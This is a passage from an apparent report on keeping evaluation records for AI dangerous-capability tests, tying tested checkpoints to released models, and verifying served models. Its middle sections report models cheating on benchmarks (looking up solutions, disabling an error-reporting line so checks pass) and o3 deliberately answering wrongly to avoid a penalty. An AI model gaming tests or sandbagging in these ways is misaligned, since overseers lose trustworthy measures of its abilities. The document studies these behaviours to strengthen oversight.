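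Kirgis and colleagues cite tests of multi-step cyberattacks in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, across several orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same amount. If a tenfold increase added 17 percentage points in the invented test, halving the budget would lower the score by about five points, or ten tasks, enough to put checkpoint A below the threshold.

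The number of attempts and the rule for combining them also matter. The developer averaged its five runs. It could instead have counted a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, which makes sense for hacking because a criminal can usually try again. That count would be between 65 tasks, if the best run included everything the others solved, and all 200. Counting only the tasks that the model solved in all five attempts would give between 0 and 55. Neither count can be calculated from the five totals, so the developer has to keep the result of every attempt at each task.

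Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives another reason to do so. Two models may have the same average score even though one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails unpredictably. Developers can plan around consistent failures much more easily.

Published comparisons show that a score can mislead when reported without the scaffold, the part of the harness that supplies the prompts, tools and step-by-step loop in which a model works. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking, ran nine models on an airline customer-service test with two scaffolds, one written for the test and one general-purpose. On the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower.

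*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced this gap to the grader. The test software computed a score only when a conversation formally ended, and the general scaffold often closed its conversations in a way that did not count as an ending. As a result, the software scored only 51% of the general scaffold's conversations, against 98% of the specialised scaffold's, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations under the test's own rule, the general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. Liu could do this without rerunning any model because HAL had published its logs.

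After the correction, some models still scored differently with the two scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 60% of tasks with the general scaffold and 49% with the specialised one, while o3 solved 38% and 49%. Each of the general scaffold's figures comes from only 40 to 82 attempts, so much of the difference may be luck. Liu also mentions earlier work on coding agents in which switching harnesses changed the outcome of no more tasks than repeating the test did. A different scaffold does not always change a score, but nobody can judge whether it did unless the record says which scaffold was used.

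The version of the grader can matter more than any of this. Liu rescored old transcripts from τ²-bench, another customer-service test, with newer versions of its grading software. On the airline tasks, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, and individual models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points. On the telecom tasks, the new software misread four files and rebuilt the simulated environment without some of its tools. The scores in those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished normally and printed a score.

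### Results that changed when someone read the transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues reviewed transcripts of 13 frontier models on the same airline test. They first looked for tasks that almost no model solved and tasks on which stronger models did relatively worse, since either pattern suggests a faulty task. Two language models then read the logs alongside the official answers and judged whether each attempt should have passed, without seeing the recorded verdict. Finally, the researchers checked each suspect task by hand.

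They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they excluded these tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

If half the tasks average 40.0% and all of them together average 20.8%, the excluded half must average about 1.6%. Dropping 25 tasks that models almost never solved would roughly double the average whether the tasks were broken or just hard. The finding therefore depends on the manual check, which is supported by Cuadron and colleagues' earlier discovery of many of the same faults.

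CAISI searched its own logs for the opposite error, in which a model succeeds by cheating. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three language models read each transcript alongside the intended solution and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that they had found cheating. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed each successful cheat.

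One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model has to find a secret string. CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up a published solution, and one in which o3 did. Across 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. o4-mini passed the automatic checks on five tasks with changes that did not properly fix the problem, in one case by disabling the line of code that reported the error.

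CVE-Bench requires a model to exploit a particular software flaw. On CAISI's 15-task version, at least five models produced the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to send a server into an endless loop with a specially crafted request. Instead, it streamed random data to the server until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

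These numbers are small, and CAISI describes successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. But a few cheated tasks could still change the outcome in the example. If checkpoint A had looked up the answers to seven of the 60 tasks it solved in an average run, its mean without them would be 53, one task below the line.

It isn't obvious that the developer should subtract those seven. A criminal's model could search the web too, and for some purposes it doesn't matter how the model succeeded. But the practice tasks have published solutions and a real company's network does not, so I expect that counting looked-up answers would overstate what the model could do to a real target.

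 The developer should record both figures and explain which one it used.

A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards also has a reason to check its model's successful attempts for cheating but not review the failed ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 attempts from five benchmarks, all of which the graders had marked as failed, and found wrong verdicts at a material rate. Because it examined only failed attempts, it could not find undeserved passes, and CAISI's search for cheating could not find undeserved failures. The auditor in the example should therefore sample from both the 300 successful attempts and the 700 failed ones.

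Some failures may be deliberate. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that the developers would penalise it for doing too well on physics questions, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose. Such an answer gets the same score as one given out of ignorance. Partly for reasons like these, the UK AI Security Institute increasingly supplements pass rates with transcript analysis, according to its article *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

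Transcripts can also mislead. To work out the correct end state of an airline task, HAL's grader replayed the official solution in the same environment the model had used, and the software added those steps to the model's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the model had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. An auditor who trusted such a record would credit the model with the grader's work. Liu recommends labelling every action as the model's, the simulated user's or the grader's.

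### The cost of keeping transcripts

Storage is no reason to throw transcripts away. At 100,000 tokens per attempt and about four bytes per token, the developer's logs take up

1,000 × 100,000 × 4 bytes = 400 million bytes, or about 400 MB.

At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing that for ten years costs about a dollar. Even if each attempt used ten million tokens, the total would be 40 GB and cost under $100 over the same period. Screenshots or copies of whole machines would take more space, but the developer can decide separately whether to keep those.

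Reading the logs takes far more work. The 1,000 transcripts contain about 75 million words, which would take one person about 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so CAISI used language models for the first pass. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by CAISI, the UK institute and others, recommends combining such tools with human oversight and validation.

A developer can also keep logs and read them later if needed. After users of SWE-bench Verified noticed that models could find fixes in a project's edit history, they checked the logs of earlier leaderboard entries to see which results the loophole had affected. They could do this because the benchmark's maintainers had kept the logs and made them public.

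### Existing templates

After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for published reports on chemical and biological tests. The criteria include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the methods used to get the best performance from the model, the number of runs and the grading process. For full credit, a developer must say which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether it set those thresholds before or after the test. The developer may withhold hazardous details if it gives them to an independent body that vouches for them.

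McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be fairly simple. But STREAM is a standard for reporting to readers, and a developer could meet it without keeping an adequate archive. The checklist has no entry for the harness version, aborted runs or human interventions. One example question and answer from each test is enough to satisfy it, but an auditor would want all the transcripts.

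In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance covering the whole evaluation process from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft advises evaluators to document their settings and consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as totals. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers wanted NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft also identifies internet access as a particularly consequential choice.

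Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, is more practical because it writes a log as the test runs, so nobody has to remember to fill in a form afterwards. Each log covers the task and model, the plan, the results, any error and the individual attempts, according to a guide on SkillsMP, a directory of instructions for AI coding tools. It also has a status, which UK AISI's *Eval Logs* lists as "started", "success" or "error", so a run that crashed can leave a record. The default log format takes up substantially less disk space than the plain-text alternative, according to the institute's *Log Files* page. Inspect is probably the best starting point for the developer in the example, although its logs would not record what an engineer did outside the software.

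Evaluators save their results in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), from a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, presents a shared format and a public collection of results from many sources. One entry in the coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* gives xAI's Grok 2 a score of 0.038 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. The entry records that the score is a proportion between 0 and 1, and that an outside group, Arcadia Impact, ran the test with Inspect version 0.3.87. These details make it much easier to compare results across laboratories, and they show whether a developer tested its own model.

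McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers' published reports frequently omit basic details of method. Academic work has similar gaps. Liu cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs. A developer may have recorded details that its public report omits. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, and notes that several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

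A completed form may still identify the model too loosely. The Grok entry identifies the model as "grok-2-1212", a name that xAI controls. A private label such as "A" is no better unless something ties it to the model's weights.

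## Identifying the tested model and following it to release

An employee of the developer can easily label a file "checkpoint A" and later move the label to a different file. For the label to still identify the tested model two years later, the developer has to tie it to the exact files it tested. Nobody can tell by inspecting the files whether an attacker or a colleague has changed them, because a model is "an uninspectable collection of weights" (Google, 2025).

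### Building a manifest

Suppose the weights of checkpoint A fill 300 files of 5 GB each. To calculate their hashes, a computer has to read every byte. At 2 GB a second, this takes

300 × 5 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 750 seconds,

or 12.5 minutes. Ten machines sharing the files could finish in 75 seconds. The best time to do it is when the harness loads the weights for the test. A hash calculated a week later shows only which files were in the folder a week later.

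The developer then lists the 300 file names in a fixed order, with each file's hash beside it. This list is the core of the manifest and takes up about 30 kilobytes. Hashing the list gives one short value, the root hash, that identifies the whole model. If someone changes a single byte in file 217, that file's hash changes, which changes the list and therefore the root hash. An auditor can compare root hashes first and go through the list to find which files changed only if the root hashes differ. A single hash of all 1,500 GB would not show which files had changed.

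The weights alone are not enough to identify the tested model, because other parts of the system also affect the output. The table compares invented manifests for A, the system the developer tested, and B, the system the developer released.

| Component | A as tested | B as released | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 300 files | 300 files, all with different hashes | They determine most of the model's abilities |
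| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Hash recorded | Same hash | The wrong tokenizer feeds the weights scrambled input |
| Adapters, small sets of extra weights | None | One, trained to refuse dangerous requests | An adapter can change behaviour while the main files stay the same |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit | 8-bit | Rounding the weights can change answers |
| System prompt | Test instructions | Product instructions | Instructions can raise or lower a score |
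| Safety filters | Off | Two filter models, each with a hash | Filters block some of what the model could do |

Only the tokenizer is the same in both columns. Some differences are deliberate, since the developer switched off the filters to measure what A could do without them. The manifests let the auditor see every difference and ask about it.

A system prompt often includes the current date, so its hash would change every day. The developer should hash the template and record separately what the software fills in. The manifest also has to state the precision in use, in addition to the file hashes, because serving software can round 16-bit weights to 8-bit as it loads them without changing the stored files.

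### Signing it

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in its model-signing specification, OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a separate signature file lists the files and their hashes, and one digital signature covers the whole list. Each entry pairs a file's location with its hash, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The developer doesn't have to repackage the model, and the same list can cover the tokenizer, configuration files and datasets.

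Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models, developed with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. One command signs a model and another verifies it. A company can sign with its own certificates, an ordinary private key, or Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which an employee logs in with an existing account and the service ties a short-lived key to that identity. The tool's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also describes support for hardware devices, which can store a private key and sign with it without releasing it, making the key harder to steal.

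Sigstore's public service publishes an entry for each signature, so a developer that wants to keep an unreleased checkpoint secret may prefer a private Sigstore installation, which OMS allows. The developer can then give a regulator the signature file without the weights.

Most interest so far has come from sites where people download models. HiddenLayer says that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. Developers that never publish their weights could use the same tool internally.

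Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section of OMS for custom notes, which would be useful for test records, but it was not yet supported when they wrote. They also planned to add fields for the model version, training data sources, hardware and compliance. Meanwhile, the developer in the example can write the precision, filter settings and system prompt into a text file and store it with the weights, so that the signature covers it too.

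### Linking A to B

Two manifests identify A and B but do not connect them. For that, the developer needs a signed account of how it made B.

Software engineers have formats for this. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains a claim about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a type of predicate that records which system built a piece of software, from what inputs and with what settings. A developer with the username ralphbean points out that model signatures, SLSA records and lists of a model's components all fit the in-toto format.

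*Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the same developer, ralphbean, follows a model from training to the Hugging Face website and then into a company's own systems. Every statement along the way identifies the model by its root hash, so the statements still refer to it even if somebody renames the folder.

In the invented example, one statement would attach the five test scores to A's root hash. Another, with B's root hash as its subject, would record that the developer made B by training A for three more weeks, and which training code version and data were used. An auditor who starts with the released model could follow these statements back to A and the 30% result. Without the second statement, the auditor would have only an engineer's recollection to connect the two hashes.

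SLSA works better for ordinary software than for models. A sceptic can rebuild many programs from the same source code and check that the result matches. Nobody is likely to repeat three weeks of training on thousands of chips to check a record, and tiny differences in the order of calculations would probably produce different weights anyway. The auditor therefore has to trust the system that wrote the record. SLSA's higher levels reduce this problem by having the build system generate and sign the record, so the engineers running a job cannot simply write their own. The OMS tool does not yet do this for models, but *Signing ML Artifacts*, a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, describes signed provenance as an aim for future releases.

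### When the hashes differ

Like a single hash, a manifest can prove that two models are identical, but it can't show whether a difference between them matters. The developer could divide A's weights into 600 files of 2.5 GB without changing any weight, and none of the new file hashes would match the old ones.

The developer has to compare what the models do, because how far the weights have moved doesn't reliably show how much behavior has changed. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, while much longer training on poetry might leave its hacking ability unchanged.

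Some mismatch between tested and released models is almost unavoidable. Developers test during training to decide what to do next, and outside testers need access before release if their findings are to influence it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life, and most of these will involve checkpoints that are never released. Mismatches are a problem when readers don't know about them, or when the developer has no good evidence that the difference is harmless.

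### Mismatches in 2025 and 2026

#### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The launch text, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version that people could download.

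LMArena objected within days, saying that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. It changed its rules and released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which, according to The Decoder (2025), showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat.

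LMArena then ranked the released version. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's 11 April post placing it 32nd. Meta had disclosed the difference, but in two words that readers could easily miss. Publishing both root hashes would have made it obvious there were two models, but voters would still have needed the transcripts to learn that one was chattier.

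#### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model with results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported scores of 75.7% with limited computing power and 87.5% with 172 times as much. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

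OpenAI confirmed that these were different models. The released o3 could process images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI also said that it had trained the preview model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles.

Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and the published totals don't show how much each one mattered. Failed requests may also explain some of the gap. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At high effort, o3 answered 37, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard.

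ARC Prize handled the mismatch well. On the day of the release, it added a note to the December article explaining that the released model was not the one it had tested.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

In the Maverick and o3 cases, the tested model did better than the released one. For a dangerous-capability test, it is more worrying when the released model does better, as happened in 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, gave results for an earlier checkpoint than the one Anthropic supplied to its partners. The earlier checkpoint completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. When AISI tested the newer checkpoint, it completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which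 no model had solved before, in three of ten.

Three successes against six is weak evidence on its own, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also found the April version stronger than the early one, and by a wide margin. Anthropic's partners did not have the early checkpoint. It was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people who had seen only the early results reasonably concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special.

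#### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

After OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, two different models had the same name. According to the update's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ordinary ChatGPT conversations used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July version. The report distinguishes the two versions by month.

OpenAI ran the August cyber tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints" rather than on the models it launched. It explained that no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities had taken place in between. The disclosure helps, but this reason covers only the purpose of the training, and training meant to improve general programming could also make a model better at hacking. The report does not identify the checkpoints more precisely, so an outsider can't tell whether "near-final" means two days or two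 weeks before the final version.

OpenAI skipped its tests of whether the August model could help improve AI systems, because the model performed similarly to the July version on several tests of general intelligence. The report also contains some evidence that the two versions are similar in biology. The July version scored 13.7% on a DNA-design test and the August version scored 12.55%. On a protein-binding test, they scored 7.6% and 5.27%. These results are only weak evidence of how the versions compare on cyberattacks or AI research.

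Safety reports can also give different scores for the same product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that scores published at launch come from the version evaluated at the time, while later comparisons may use newer versions. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September, after finding a misconfigured test. Anyone quoting a score from such a report should therefore note the report's date as well as the model's version.

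### Three ways to deal with a later checkpoint

The developer in the example can repeat all the tests on B, run a smaller test to see whether A's results still hold, or explain in writing why the extra training doesn't matter.

A full retest needs the fewest assumptions, because the developer doesn't have to guess which abilities have changed and the result applies directly to the released model. Rerunning the hacking test would not cost much. One thousand attempts of up to 150,000 tokens each would use at most 150 million tokens, or $1,500 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

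But the hacking test is only part of a full assessment, and other parts need people. Experts have to probe the model by hand, outside testers need time, and somebody has to review the transcripts. The EU's Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most risks and test methods, which is longer than the gap between A and B. If the developer keeps training during those four weeks, the testers will always be testing an old model. A strict rule would force the developer to freeze the model for that long before each release, which may be reasonable for a major launch but is hard to justify for a small correction.

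As a compromise, the developer can run a bridging test, repeating part of the original test on B under the same conditions and comparing the results with A's. This can catch a large change in a day or two, and a bad result can trigger the full retest. However, the developer has to choose what to include and may leave out the ability that changed.

A written argument that earlier test results still apply takes the least work and is sometimes enough. If the developer has only divided the same weights among more files, nobody needs to repeat a hacking test. If a change affects the model's output, the argument depends on how well the developer can predict side effects. Anthropic did not foresee the harm from a single instruction to keep Claude Code's text short, and predicting the effects of three weeks of training is much harder.

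A good written argument would list every difference between the manifests, explain why each is harmless, and name the evidence that would prove the argument wrong. OpenAI's statement about its near-final checkpoints is a very short example. It would be stronger if it included the checkpoints' hashes, the amount of training between them and the final model, and a few cyber scores from the final model.

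### When the law requires a new assessment

The laws leave much of this choice to the developer. They also use different tests for whether a change is important enough.

| Regime | Trigger | Who applies it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reasonable grounds to think a change has materially undermined the case that the risks are acceptable | Developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Before release, for a deliberate change to the model |
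| California SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" model | Developer, under its own published framework | Before or at release |
| Illinois act | New or "substantially modified" model | Developer, under its own published framework | Before or at release |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | New model or "substantial modification" | Developer, under criteria from the Commerce Department | Before or at release |

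#### The EU Code

The Code is the most specific about changes to the model itself. Its examples of grounds for a new assessment include further training, access to more tools, and more computing power for each answer, if these materially change what the model can do. When a developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish the assessment and update its Model Report before putting the changed model on the market. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The developer in the example could use a bridging test to show that the hacking results from A are still appropriate.

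The Code also has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A model can qualify for a particular risk by comparison with a "safe reference model". Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
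- The developer knows of no other difference that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The developer must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and justify the comparison with the reference model in its Model Report. It can then skip some duties, such as bringing in independent outside evaluators. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

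Checkpoint A probably could not serve as the reference for B. A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published, or have gone through the full risk assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The Code treats each version as a separate model for these comparisons. Checkpoint A was only a step on the way to B, and the developer is unlikely to have sent the AI Office a report on it. The developer's previous released model would be a more natural reference, but B is likely to score higher than that model.

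#### The American laws

The Illinois act requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The act leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to describe in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to qualify. California's SB 53 uses the same approach.

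This flexibility lets developers adapt their criteria as training methods change, but also lets them write lenient rules, such as counting a model as substantially modified only when it gets a new name. An auditor could check whether a developer followed its rule but would have no statutory definition to compare the rule with.

In the invented example, the developer can't avoid the report by calling the last three weeks of training minor. It never released A, so B is a new model under both states' laws. But the laws don't specify whether a test of A counts as an assessment of B. The developer has to settle that in its framework, and a careful developer would state how much further training is allowed before old results expire.

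The House text of the federal FRONTIER Act would define a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of model weights and a new feature.

This wording is oddly narrow. If the developer later trains B for another month and offers the result through the same product with the same features, the model may be much better at hacking, yet the developer has arguably not changed how it deploys the model. The same bill's definition of a frontier model mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside any "other substantial modification", which suggests that training does count. The definition of a substantial change is also partly circular, since a change qualifies only if it requires the kind of assessment the developer is deciding whether to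 do.

If Congress passed the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue detailed criteria. The department could fix the problem by including changes to the weights in the criteria and setting limits on further training or on increases in test scores.

### A bridging test for checkpoint B

Suppose the developer chooses a bridging test. Once B is final, the developer draws 50 of the 200 hacking tasks at random and gives B two attempts at each, using the same harness, prompts and token budget as before, with the filters off. That is 100 attempts, a tenth of the original test. The developer then compares B's success rate with A's on the same 50 tasks, using the five attempts per task it already has for A. It will have decided in advance to run the full test if B scores more than five percentage points higher.

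The original runs show how much luck affects the comparison. A's five totals have a variance of 14.5, which works out at 14.5 ÷ 200 = 0.0725 per attempt. If B's results vary about as much, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√[0.0725 ÷ 50 × (1/2 + 1/5)] ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. If B is exactly as capable as A, it will still exceed the five-point limit about 6% of the time and trigger an unnecessary retest. If B is ten points better, the test will miss this about 6% of the time. If B is five points better, enough to solve ten more of the 200 tasks, the test will miss it half the time. A full retest would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points.

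These figures assume that any improvement is spread fairly evenly across the tasks, which may be wrong. Further training might teach B one new technique that lets it solve four tasks A never could. A random sample of 50 would include none of those four about 31% of the time. Even if it included one or two, the total might barely change. The developer should therefore also look at individual tasks, and read the transcript whenever B solves a task that A failed five times.

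The result is better suited to keeping safeguards than to removing them. A already requires the extra safeguards because it scored 30%, and a B score near 30% would support keeping them. If B scored 26% on the tasks where A scored 30%, that would not be enough to show that B is below the 27% line, because a model as capable as A would score that low or lower about one time in ten. The developer should run the full test before dropping the safeguards.

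The bridging test has limits that more attempts would not fix. It covers only hacking, so it could miss a change in B's knowledge of biology. It also can't show whether B has become more willing to help criminals, because the tasks measure ability. The developer chose the prompts while working with earlier checkpoints, so they may suit A better than B, in which case B's score would understate its ability. If the extra training data included solutions to the tasks, B's score could rise without any improvement in its ability to attack a real network.

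Small increases can also add up over repeated updates. Suppose the developer releases six more versions, each scoring four points higher than the last. If it compares each version only with its predecessor, every true increase is below the five-point limit, yet the score climbs from 30% to 54%. The developer should instead compare each new version with the last one that went through the full test. Under a similar protection in the EU's Code, a model that qualifies as "similarly safe" becomes a reference for the next one only if it meets the conditions for a reference model itself.

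The record of the bridging test should contain both root hashes, the five-point rule, all 100 transcripts and the method of drawing the 50 tasks. The method matters because a developer that picked the tasks by hand could choose ones that A had solved every time, on which B could not score higher.

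## Proving that the model being served is the tested one

The manifest for checkpoint B lists the files that the developer meant to release, but the servers may be running something else. An engineer can point a server at an old folder, and a company that resells access to a model can save money by quietly swapping in a cheaper one. The serving software can also malfunction while the weights stay the same, which a hash of the weights would not reveal. For example, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks prevented the most likely next tokens from appearing, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

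Evidence about the servers can come from secure enclaves, mathematical proofs, questions sent through the public interface, or re-running a sample of logged answers. Each method compares the running system with a reference that the checker chooses. If the auditor in the example chooses A, an honest developer will fail, because the product is B. The auditor should check the servers against B's manifest, then use the bridging test to judge how far A's 30% result applies to B.

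### Secure enclaves

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer that won't hand over its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its test. It works as follows:

1. A processor starts an enclave from a public software image. The enclave creates a pair of keys, and the chip signs a report containing the public key and a hash of the image.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they have inspected. The developer then encrypts its weights, and the auditor its test code and questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
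3. The enclave hashes everything it has received and runs the test in a sandbox, where neither the test code nor the model's code can interfere with those hashes.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the hashes to a single overall result, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
5. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another enclave. This one fetches the statement from the log, hashes the weights and shuts down if they don't match.
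6. A customer sends an encrypted question. Along with the answer comes a signed report linking the weights, the test result, the question and the answer, which the customer's computer can check against the log.

If the developer put checkpoint A through this process and then tried to use A's result to serve checkpoint B, the serving enclave would shut down. The developer would have to test B before serving it.

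The auditor keeps the test code secret, so the developer can't read it and point out mistakes. This makes a faulty grader, like the one Liu found in the airline test, a little harder to catch. The enclave also publishes only the overall result, so nobody can find the fault later by reading transcripts unless the auditor's code saves them.

#### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary CPUs. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and reduced its weights to 4-bit precision so that it would fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

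The 4-bit model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, while a 16-bit version on a graphics processor answered 58.9% correctly. The 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on similar machines without an enclave, so the enclave itself did not cause the gap. The researchers attributed it to the lower precision and a shorter limit on the model's input.

The prototype was very slow. It handled 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on the graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, which is about 48 times as much. (The paper's own headline figure is 21.7 times, but that matches the $2.61 cost of a central processor without an enclave.) The 1,000 hacking attempts in the example, at up to 150,000 tokens each, would take

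150,000,000 ÷ 1.84 ≈ 82 million seconds,

or 2.6 years on one machine, for a model far smaller than any frontier system. A hacking test also needs a practice network. If the network stayed outside the enclave, whoever ran it could fake the target machine's replies, and the chip would sign the result anyway.

The protocol has an optional first stage that deals with the memory limit. The developer loads the full model into an enclave, which produces the 4-bit version and signs a statement that it came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then serve the full model and point to the 4-bit version's audit as a valid approximation. The signature proves where the 4-bit version came from, but if the full model is better at hacking, as it was at answering knowledge questions, an audit for dangerous capabilities will understate the danger.

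#### Graphics processors

Nvidia has built enclave features into its recent graphics processors, and these remove most of the slowdown. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, served Llama 3 8B on a single H100 with the protection on and off. With 64 requests at once, the protected chip produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15%. Customers also waited 9% to 16% longer for the first token.

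An 8-billion-weight model fits on one chip, but a frontier model needs many. The enclave technology that Schnabl and colleagues considered did not, at the time, cover several graphics processors at once. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes support as inconsistent across different kinds of AI chip, and its method is designed so that no enclave has to hold the whole model.

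An enclave can cover more than the weights if the developer loads other components into it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Its signed record includes the model, the prompt template and the scoring rubric, along with hashes of the application and the time. A developer could treat its system prompt and safety filters the same way. Bicakci reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud already runs a language-model service in enclaves, with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Anthropic has also published a technical approach to confidential inference. Such systems have mainly been meant to hide weights and customers' data from whoever runs the machines, but the same signed reports can identify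 the model.

Enclaves have also had serious security flaws. Researchers have inferred secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, broken protected software by interrupting it at chosen moments, and given processors false information about which memory they were using. Makers can fix many of these flaws. The signed report identifies the enclave's software, so customers can reject versions with known weaknesses.

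These attacks are a bigger worry in an audit than in most uses of enclaves. A bank that rents protected machines from a cloud company mainly fears a rogue employee or a burglar. In an audit, the company being audited may own the building, and it has good engineers and years of physical access to the machines. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same audit on hardware from several makers and decide later which signatures to trust. This makes the result harder to fake but puts the weights at greater risk, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak them.

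### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly while keeping some of the numbers in it secret. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It then runs the model on a question, and software turns every step of the calculation into equations and uses them to produce a proof that the committed weights give this answer to this question. The checker can verify the proof without seeing the weights, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

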